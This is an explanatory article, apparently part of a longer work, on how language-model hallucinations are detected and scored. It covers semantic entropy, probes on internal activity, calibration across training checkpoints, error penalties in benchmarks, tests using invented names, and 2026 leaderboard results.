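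The abstention training began after the model had formed its habits of answering. To test whether explicit uncertainty could prevent overconfident errors, researchers could train a model from the start on biography data that includes sentences saying some people's birthplaces are unknown. If the model learned to use such sentences for unfamiliar names, its probability of naming a particular city for a held-out person should stay low when recall begins. If it used them only for the people described that way in training, the overconfident errors should appear as before.

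## Detecting hallucination from confidence and internal signals

In the biography model, the lookup that recalled James Frida Zhu's birthplace also returned a city for people the model had no stored information about. A user can't tell from one answer whether the city was recalled or made up. Software might be able to if it has access to more samples, or to the model's probabilities and internal activity. The biography model was less confident on average about unfamiliar people, but a detector has to judge individual answers.

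### One question, ten samples

Suppose we ask a chatbot ten times where James Frida Okafor was born. It replies "Lagos" four times, "Okafor was born in Lagos" twice, "Cairo" twice, and "Lima" and "Oslo" once each.

Token probability, the probability the model gives to the whole answer, takes the least compute of any confidence measure. It needs only one answer, but it splits the probability of a single meaning between different wordings. If the model gives a probability of 0.4 to "Lagos" and 0.2 to a full sentence with the same answer, the total for Lagos is 0.6, but token probability measures only one wording at a time. Long answers also score lower just because they have more tokens, so researchers often average the log probability over the tokens instead.

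Self-consistency is the share of sampled replies that agree with the most common answer. Six of the ten replies name Lagos, so self-consistency is 0.6.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, uses all the groups and not just the largest. It is calculated from the share of samples with each meaning:

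semantic entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.09. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30. Counting the two wordings of Lagos as separate answers would raise the entropy to 1.47 and make the model look more uncertain than it is.

The grouping usually depends on a second language model, which judges whether each of two answers implies the other. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that these judgements are noisy and that the result can depend on the order of the samples. Suppose the second model matches "Lagos" with both "Lagos, Nigeria" and "Lagos, Portugal", but doesn't match those two with each other. All three may form one group if "Lagos" comes first, but two groups if it comes last. Li and Du avoid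 this problem by letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

No way of grouping helps with the last row of this table.

| What the model has | Ten answers | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's birthplace, stored | Shanghai ten times | 1.0 | 0 |
| A spread-out guess about Okafor | Ten different cities | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| An overconfident error about Okafor | Lagos ten times | 1.0 | 0 |

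Like the self-contradiction score in the Pythia study, both measures miss errors that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit by claiming to detect only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations that they define as arbitrary wrong answers.

### When the model repeats the same error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this limit matters. They compared the model's most likely answer to a question with 15 further sampled answers, and called it a self-consistent error if all 16 were wrong and had the same meaning.

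They counted these errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

A model can make a self-consistent error even when it assigns the wrong answer a probability below 1. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. For a one-token answer, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to one wrong city and 0.1 to another, the first city's probability rises to 0.988, and it is the answer in all 15 samples about 83% of the time. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, that would happen about 21%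 of the time.

To compare detectors fairly, the researchers built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one in which every error was self-consistent and one in which none was. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers on TriviaQA from its wrong ones.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
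| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The definition of a self-consistent error almost guarantees a score near or below 0.5. Such an error has an entropy of zero, and no correct answer can have less, so the detector can never rank the error as more uncertain than a correct answer. The few scores slightly above 0.5 suggest that the entropy calculation differed in some detail from the test that selected the errors.

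The probe's result is more informative because the definition does not guarantee that the probe will fail. The probe, a small neural network that took the activity at the last token as input, lost accuracy but stayed well above chance. The activity therefore contains some information about these errors that repeated sampling does not reveal.

For the second model, Tan and colleagues used the fact that models rarely share self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5 14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B made the same error consistently only 9.6% of the time. They gave the answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's activity, and combined the two scores:

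combined score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the second model

When a 72-billion-parameter model checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one, the best λ was 1, meaning the smaller model's own activity added nothing. The larger model may have known more of the answers. But a second model with only 3 billion parameters also raised the AUC, from 0.825 to 0.845, so greater knowledge probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

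Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training, but they did not establish the source. Reinforcement learning on a model's own false statements could also cause these errors, as could the lookup that gives confident answers about unfamiliar people.

### Why a base model should be calibrated over meanings

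Repeated answers would be less of a problem if the model were usually right when its samples agreed. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, call this property semantic calibration. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

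Pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, so it isn't obvious why it should produce calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration with a three-step argument but fully prove only the first step.

They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when a certain simple adjustment cannot lower its loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the most common answer by the same factor, which may depend only on the model's confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions for which its confidence is 70%. Multiplying the most common answer's probability by 0.643 and rescaling lowers its share from 0.7 to 0.6, which reduces the average loss on those questions by about 0.023 nats. As in Kalai and colleagues' argument, a miscalibrated model always has some avoidable loss.

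Next, they assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible but unproven, and it is weaker than assuming the model is optimal overall.

The last step asks when the adjustment is easy. A language model can change only the probability of its next token, so it has to spread the adjustment over the tokens of the answer. Let *g* be the chance that the answer will end up in the most common group if the model picks a particular token next. The required change is

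new token probability ∝ old token probability × [1 + (*f* − 1) × *g*]

where *f* is the factor for the whole answer, 0.643 in the example. If the answer starts with "Shanghai" and Shanghai is the most common answer, *g* is 1 and the token's probability is multiplied by 0.643. If it starts with "Cairo", *g* is 0 and the multiplier is 1. If it starts with "The", as in "The city is Shanghai", and 70% of such answers go on to name Shanghai, the multiplier is 0.75. The model can make this adjustment only if its activity already contains an estimate of *g*, including before the first token. It needs to be able to predict its own answer, but not whether that answer is correct.

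This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning can break the calibration because it doesn't minimise cross-entropy, so the first step no longer applies. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can also break it because the model often can't predict the answer before working through them.

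### What happened in the tests

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were calibrated about as well as large ones, although they were right less often.

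An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was tested on maths problems, mostly at competition level. The base model's calibration error (roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.02 to 0.03 when it answered directly and 0.20 when it reasoned first. The post-trained version's error ranged from 0.13 to 0.95, depending on the style of answer.

The post-trained models were mostly overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B tested which part of post-training was responsible. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. The theory predicts this pattern because fine-tuning on examples still minimises cross-entropy and preference training doesn't, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

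Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. On school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong. For example, if 60% of the attempts at each problem reach the right answer, the confidence is 60% but the most common answer is right every time. The researchers tested chain-of-thought reasoning only on maths, so reasoning may affect calibration differently on questions about birthplaces.

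They also tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Across five model sizes and three answer styles, calibration was worse when answers were harder to predict. Most of the hard-to-predict cases involved chain-of-thought reasoning, so these 15 results don't separate predictability very well from other effects of reasoning.

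A model can be semantically calibrated over a whole set of questions and still be overconfident on part of it. Nakkiran and colleagues outline an extension of the theory in which a model should be calibrated on each group of questions if it can tell the groups apart and its training text covers them all. Large base models can often distinguish real names from invented ones, so they might be calibrated about unfamiliar people if their training text contains enough statements about such people. None of the 650 experiments separated familiar people from unfamiliar ones, so it remains unknown whether large models are calibrated in this way.

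### Does confidence change when knowledge does?

A model or detector can be well calibrated for the wrong reason. It might give low confidence to every question about obscure rivers because models usually get such questions wrong. If the model then learned about those rivers, the confidence would stay low.

In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) used pretraining checkpoints to test whether methods have persistent calibration, meaning that their confidence keeps matching what the model knows as training continues, without new labels. They tested Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Marin 8B, another open model with public checkpoints, on TriviaQA and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

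They compared two main sources of confidence. One was self-consistency, computed from the model's ten most probable answers instead of random samples. The other was a small trained add-on that makes the model rate an answer from 0 to 9. For Olmo 3, they trained the add-on at 10%, 20% and 30% of pretraining and tested it at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained it on the first three available checkpoints and tested it on the last three. For comparison, they also trained an "oracle" add-on using the test checkpoints themselves, but with different questions from those in the test.

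A method could do well on this test without tracking knowledge, because most questions that one checkpoint answers correctly are also easy for the next. On *Jeopardy!*, reusing an earlier checkpoint's confidence for later Marin checkpoints still gave an AUC of 0.831.

They therefore built knowledge contrast sets, each containing the questions that one checkpoint in a pair answers correctly and the other answers incorrectly. Between 40% and 100% of pretraining, for example, the smaller Olmo model changed from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 TriviaQA questions and from right to wrong on 226, which gives a contrast set of 753 questions. Confidence based only on the question must be the same at both checkpoints, so it can't show which checkpoint's answer is right.

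Because exactly one of the two answers is correct, the two confidences need to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues adjust them with

adjusted *p*₁ = *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / [*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)]

Suppose the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6. The chance that only the first answer is right is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.44, gives about 0.73 and 0.27.

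This calculation treats the two outcomes as independent, although the later checkpoint developed from the earlier one. The assumption seems to make little difference, since an adjustment fitted to the data produced similar results, and neither version changes which of the two answers has higher confidence.

The table shows the results for Marin on *Jeopardy!*. The last column, calculated from the study's scores, is how often the correct answer got the higher confidence. It gives equal weight to questions the model learned and questions it forgot, and counts ties as half.

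| Source of confidence | AUC, all questions | AUC, contrast sets | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusting the later checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.735 | 50% |
| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 67% |
| Add-on trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 70% |
| Oracle add-on | 0.890 | 0.825 | 73% |

Self-consistency nearly matches the oracle when all questions are included, but is well behind it on the contrast sets. There, it is only slightly better than always trusting the later checkpoint, which was right in about three-quarters of cases. The oracle led on the contrast sets for all three models and both sets of questions, although its lead over self-consistency ranged from 0.017 to 0.114.

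Self-consistency still responded to changes in knowledge. Across the six combinations of model and question set, the correct answer got the higher confidence 63% to 68% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

### Training on several checkpoints

An add-on trained on one checkpoint may rely on features that stop being useful at later checkpoints. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a single add-on on several checkpoints. For Marin on *Jeopardy!*, this raised the contrast-set AUC of the add-on trained on earlier checkpoints from 0.562 to 0.759. The oracle's AUC barely changed, from 0.824 to 0.825.

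The size of the gain depends on the measure. On TriviaQA, the same change raised Marin's AUC from 0.642 to 0.806, but when learned and forgotten questions had equal weight, the share of correct answers ranked higher rose only from 61.1% to 61.4%. Most of the AUC improvement therefore came from giving later checkpoints more confidence in general. On *Jeopardy!*, the equally weighted share rose from 62% to 70%, which is better evidence that the add-on had learned to track individual facts. AUC gains were smaller for the Olmo models, and the 7-billion-parameter model showed none on TriviaQA when training used only earlier checkpoints.

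Several checkpoints provide both more answers to learn from and more versions of the model's weights. In tests that separated the two, the variety of weights seemed to matter more.

On the smaller Olmo model, add-ons also transferred better from an early checkpoint to a late one than the reverse. An add-on trained at 10% of pretraining had an AUC of 0.870 on all questions at 100%, while one trained at 100% had an AUC of only 0.671 at 10%. Wang and colleagues suggest that features present early in training tend to persist, while an add-on trained later can rely on features that did not yet exist at the earlier checkpoint.

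None of the trained add-ons transferred well to biomedical questions, where even the oracle lost most of its advantage. The earliest Olmo checkpoint had already been trained on more than half a trillion tokens and answered about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly. The study therefore shows how confidence changes as a model learns more facts, but not whether overconfidence begins at the same time as recall.

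### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty?

Researchers disagree about what good calibration implies. A model may be well calibrated because it has information about its own knowledge, so that its confidence rises when it learns a fact. It may also be using a rule of thumb about which questions are hard. A student who has never studied geography could be well calibrated about the class's marks by predicting that most people will know the capital of France and few will know the capital of Palau.

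Xiao and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues re-examined, support the second view. They trained a separate model to predict whether other models' answers were correct, and its predictions were at least as well calibrated as those models' predictions about their own answers. If a separate model can do this, calibration doesn't require access to the answering model's knowledge.

Wang and colleagues ran this outside model on the contrast sets. For the smaller Olmo model on TriviaQA, it had an AUC of 0.808, slightly above the oracle's 0.795. It did worse relative to the oracle for the larger Olmo model and Marin. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the outside model does well when its own knowledge includes the right answer, and that this knowledge covers fewer of the answers that separate the checkpoints of stronger models.

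That explanation is convincing, but it also shows a limit of contrast sets. Because both checkpoints face the same question, contrast sets rule out confidence based only on the question, but not confidence based on how plausible the answer looks. For Marin on *Jeopardy!*, an earlier checkpoint judging the later checkpoints' answers reached an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.760 for the later checkpoints' own self-consistency, even though the earlier checkpoint had no access to what the later ones had learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may still find a correct answer more plausible than another checkpoint's mistake, even if its own answer is also wrong.

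In the other five combinations, self-consistency outperformed this baseline. The add-on trained on earlier checkpoints did so in only three of six. The evidence therefore favours some link between a model's confidence and its current knowledge, at least for self-consistency. But a high AUC on an ordinary set of questions is poor evidence for that link, since reused confidence scores can also produce one.

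Wang and colleagues also showed that good performance on one checkpoint reveals little about the method behind it. They trained an add-on with correct labels for one checkpoint and random labels for the next. The add-on generally stayed accurate on the first checkpoint and failed on the second. Many different rules can therefore predict a model's errors equally well at one checkpoint, but only some of them keep working when the model's knowledge changes.

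### False names and dates in long answers

Chatbots often write several paragraphs that mix true and false details, so a single confidence score for the whole response is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

The researchers asked models for detailed answers about famous people, court cases, scientific topics and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each person, place, date or reference in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. They trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activity in a layer near the end of the network. The probe gives each token a score between 0 and 1. The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong,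 such as the last two digits of "2002".

For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe detected hallucinations in long answers with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. A probe trained together with small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. The linear probe adds almost no computation, whereas semantic entropy requires many samples.

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. Suppose a long answer contains 50 names and dates, five of them false. Suppose also that the detector's scores for the true and false details follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true details would catch about 70% of the false ones. The user would see about eight warnings, more than half of them mistaken. At an AUC of 0.71, a threshold with the same 10% false alarm rate would catch only about 31% of the false details.

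The labels are imperfect too. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. In a separate test with errors inserted into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. At these rates, if one detail in five were false, about 44% of the details labelled false would be true. Obeso and colleagues also counted a detail as hallucinated when the search found too little information to decide. A probe trained on such labels could learn to flag obscure details as well as false ones.

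The probes transferred better than these problems might suggest. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short trivia questions, but probes trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones. The probes also detected wrong answers in maths, although their training labels covered only names, dates and similar details.

Probes trained on one model could also find hallucinations in text that another model had written. This is useful because labels are expensive, but it makes the probes' results harder to interpret. The model reading the text has no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote it, so the probe must be responding at least partly to the text itself or to the reading model's knowledge of the subject.

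Obeso and colleagues also built a prototype that stops and declines to answer when a probe's score is too high. They did not report results separately for consistent and inconsistent errors, so it is unclear whether the prototype would stop errors that a model repeats with confidence. In Tan and colleagues' experiments on short answers, probes did worse on consistent errors than on inconsistent ones for every model and both sets of questions.

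## Scoring answers, errors and abstentions

A developer could make a chatbot decline to answer whenever a hallucination detector flags its answer. The chatbot would give fewer false answers, but also fewer correct ones, because detectors flag some correct answers too. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how a test scores refusals.

Most tests report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. An alternative is to subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer:

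score = correct answers − *L* × wrong answers

The table compares two models on a test of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −100 | 0 |

Model A scores higher on accuracy, but model B scores higher under both penalties. The models would tie if each wrong answer deducted one-seventh of a point, so A wins only when the penalty is smaller than that.

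Suppose the two models have stored the same facts, and A guesses on the 40 questions that B declines. The guesses give A five more correct answers and 35 more wrong ones. Accuracy counts those five the same as answers based on stored facts. Multiple-choice tests make the problem worse. With four options per question, a model that has stored 60 of 100 answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%, the same as a model that has stored 70 and leaves 30 blank.

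If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. They argue that this is why hallucinations survive post-training. Developers choose models, data and training methods partly by accuracy, so they tend to favor models that guess.

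Accuracy can be misleading, as tests of two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues tested o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions. They first gave the models each question alone, then added an instruction to guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
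| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no instruction to guess, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so it was right on about 9% of those extra answers, compared with 43% of the questions it had chosen to answer without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

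Abstention rates also depend on the set-up. In figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which Kalai and colleagues quoted in 2025, the corresponding GPT-5 model declined 52% of SimpleQA questions rather than 63%.

### Stating the penalty in the question

If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is better than the zero it would get for abstaining if

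*p* > *t*, where *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The threshold *t* is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and nothing for an error.

Error penalties are an old idea, but tests of language models have usually applied them without stating them in the prompt. A model that correctly estimates a 60% chance of being right then has no way to work out whether it should answer. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error could do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift.

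To test the idea, they ran four models on all of SimpleQA in February 2026. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its two responses are consistent. If they are, it gives the first response, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Penalty 1, rubric not stated | Accuracy, rubric stated | Penalty 1, rubric stated |
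|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns score the same responses differently, so the difference between them is the error rate. For GPT-5, the check reduced errors from about 44% to 14% of questions and raised abstentions from about 7% to 44%. Roughly 30 of every 37 answers it removed were wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop from 0.49 to 0.42 and might reject the check.

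The errors that remained are ones where the model judged both of its responses consistent, so they probably include many overconfident errors.

The results support penalizing errors more clearly than they support stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty helped the models without the check, most of all Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With the check, stating the penalty added just 0.02–0.05 to scores.

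The improvement in accuracy under a stated rubric is also less informative than it looks. Because the model was instructed never to abstain, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two responses. The small gains show that a second attempt helps, but they don't measure the effect of abstaining.

When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, so each model must have answered some questions on which its chance of being right was below the stated threshold.

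The experiment shows which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt the check. It doesn't show that accuracy-based scoring caused the models' hallucinations, because the researchers didn't train any models under different scoring rules. That claim is plausible, but it depends on how developers are likely to respond to leaderboards.

### What popular benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. The benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics, programming and instruction following, and nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

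The exception was WildBench, which uses another language model to grade responses to real users on a 10-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An honest refusal could therefore score lower than a false answer.

One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model could answer every question wrongly and still have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer a confidence of 0%.

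They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not be enough, because models that guess would still score better on most other tests. They would rather add open rubrics to the benchmarks developers already use.

A good objection to this, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot where James Frida Okafor was born doesn't add that a wrong answer loses three points. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution on request, and a model could learn to be cautious only when the prompt mentions a penalty. Tests with an unstated penalty are closer to ordinary use, but their designers have to decide how harmful each error is.

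Sorting responses into correct, wrong and declined also loses information. If the answer is Cairo, "I would guess Lagos, but I'm not sure" and a confident "Lagos" both count as wrong, even though the first is more useful.

### Asking about things that do not exist

Researchers can also ask finished chatbots about invented names. These correspond to the held-out people in the biography experiments, except that each held-out person had a birthplace in the experiment's invented world. An invented entity in a chatbot test has no true attributes, so the only right response is to say that it is unknown.

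A large test of this kind comes from microbiology. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked 57 models about 200 invented species of bacteria, with 50 names of each of these types:

- **English words**, such as "Amber Field"
- **Invented Latin**, such as "Solispira lumina"
- **A real genus with an invented second part**, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum"
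- **An invented genus with a real second part**, such as "Temporibacter coli"

The models had to rate what was known about each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or answer "NA" if they didn't recognise it. The researchers counted any of the three ratings as a hallucination.

Of the 11,399 responses, 33.6% were hallucinations by this definition, 66% were correct rejections, and the rest were technical failures. Hallucination rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and include many small ones, so the average does not estimate the rate for current chatbots.

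Small differences at the top of the ranking could easily be due to chance. For example, GPT-5 nano accepted one invented name and GPT-5 accepted five.

The prompt mattered too, at least for weaker models. Llama 3 8B accepted 98% of the invented names when the prompt described the ratings briefly, and 74% when it included detailed criteria and an instruction to answer "NA" for unrecognised species. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had error rates of at most 1.5% with every prompt.

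This test measures whether a model claims that information about an invented species exists. It doesn't show whether the model would invent traits for the species, or how much probability it would give them. The software always chose the most likely response, so the results don't show whether an error was an overconfident answer or a guess made when probability was spread over several responses.

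### Is the name really absent?

Münch and colleagues note that most training corpora are not public, and they don't report checking the names they used against one. Outsiders can't do this check for most commercial chatbots.

The training text should contain no mention of a bacterium called Amber Field, although the words "Amber Field" must occur somewhere on the web, for example as a person's name or a description of a landscape. A register of accepted bacterial names can confirm that no such species exists, but not that nobody has ever written about one by mistake or in fiction.

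Researchers have several partial solutions:

- **Search the training text.** This is possible for models with public training data, as Srinivas and colleagues showed with Pythia.
- **Use random strings.** A long random identifier is very unlikely to occur by chance, but models may treat it differently from a realistic name, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.
- **Use recent entities.** Anything that appeared after the training data ended, such as the songs that Ferrando and colleagues used, should be missing from it. This requires a reliable cut-off date, and developers may update a chatbot without announcing a new one.
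- **Generate new names for each test.** Once researchers publish a list of invented names, later models may train on it. Münch and colleagues published theirs with the paper, so a future model could reject those 200 names because it has read that they are fake.

None of these methods can prove that a name is absent from a model's training data when that data is private. The more realistic a name is, the more likely it is to exist somewhere. A sensible compromise is to create many realistic names, discard any that return search results, and treat the remaining uncertainty as a small error in the labels.

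### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs one of the main tests of factual recall that penalize errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools such as web search, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

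In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The table separates correct answers, errors and abstentions for the two models with enough published figures to calculate them. Its values are based on rounded numbers.

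| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The two models resemble A and B in the opening example. Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Fable 5.1 would score higher at any penalty below about 0.5, but at a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2.

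The leaderboard also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all answers that are not fully correct

For Fable 5.1 this rate is about 69%, although only 22% of its responses were wrong. The rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, so it measures caution more than reliability. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, so it can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

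The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to half of the questions it now declines or only partly answers, and made no new errors. Its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 (69%) to 22/27 (81%).

Artificial Analysis includes the hallucination rate in its main index of model intelligence. Accuracy on these questions has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. In the example, Fable 5.1 would gain 0.5 points on the index from accuracy and lose about 0.6 from the hallucination rate, so learning more facts would slightly lower its score. The index still gives models some credit for declining to answer, unlike most of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey. The net score would also give this credit, without penalizing models for learning more facts.

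A new model can score higher overall and still be less cautious. On the original version of the test, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

Developers' reports show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had no access to outside sources. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, so it would look better than Mythos 5 on accuracy alone, even though its net score was slightly lower.

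Anthropic had earlier tested Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions, also without web search or other tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the model's system card, reports 60.1% correct and 12.9% unsure, which leaves 27% wrong. The previous model, Opus 4.6, got 41% right.

Scores on AA-Omniscience have risen quickly since late 2025. At its launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score is now 54, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. A model can raise its net score by learning more facts or by declining to answer more often, so the increase alone doesn't show which happened. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's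 high ranking to a low hallucination rate, and OpenAI's and xAI's high rankings mainly to accuracy.

Memorisation of the test questions probably doesn't explain the current results. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between scores on public and private questions. These figures all measure what models can recall from their weights, and a chatbot with web search may make fewer errors. But search won't remove the incentive to guess, because it can't find answers to some questions.

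### Better tests from the training evidence

Research on how hallucination develops suggests several changes to these tests. The table separates what researchers and developers already do from what is only inferred from the training evidence.

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Report correct, wrong and declined answers separately | Established on SimpleQA and in some system cards |
| Penalise wrong answers | Established on AA-Omniscience, but rare in the 2025 survey |
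| State the penalty in the question | Proposed, with one experiment on four models |
| Ask about invented entities | Established in research |
| Pair known entities with similar unknown ones | Established in research on internal signals; an inference for scoring chatbots |
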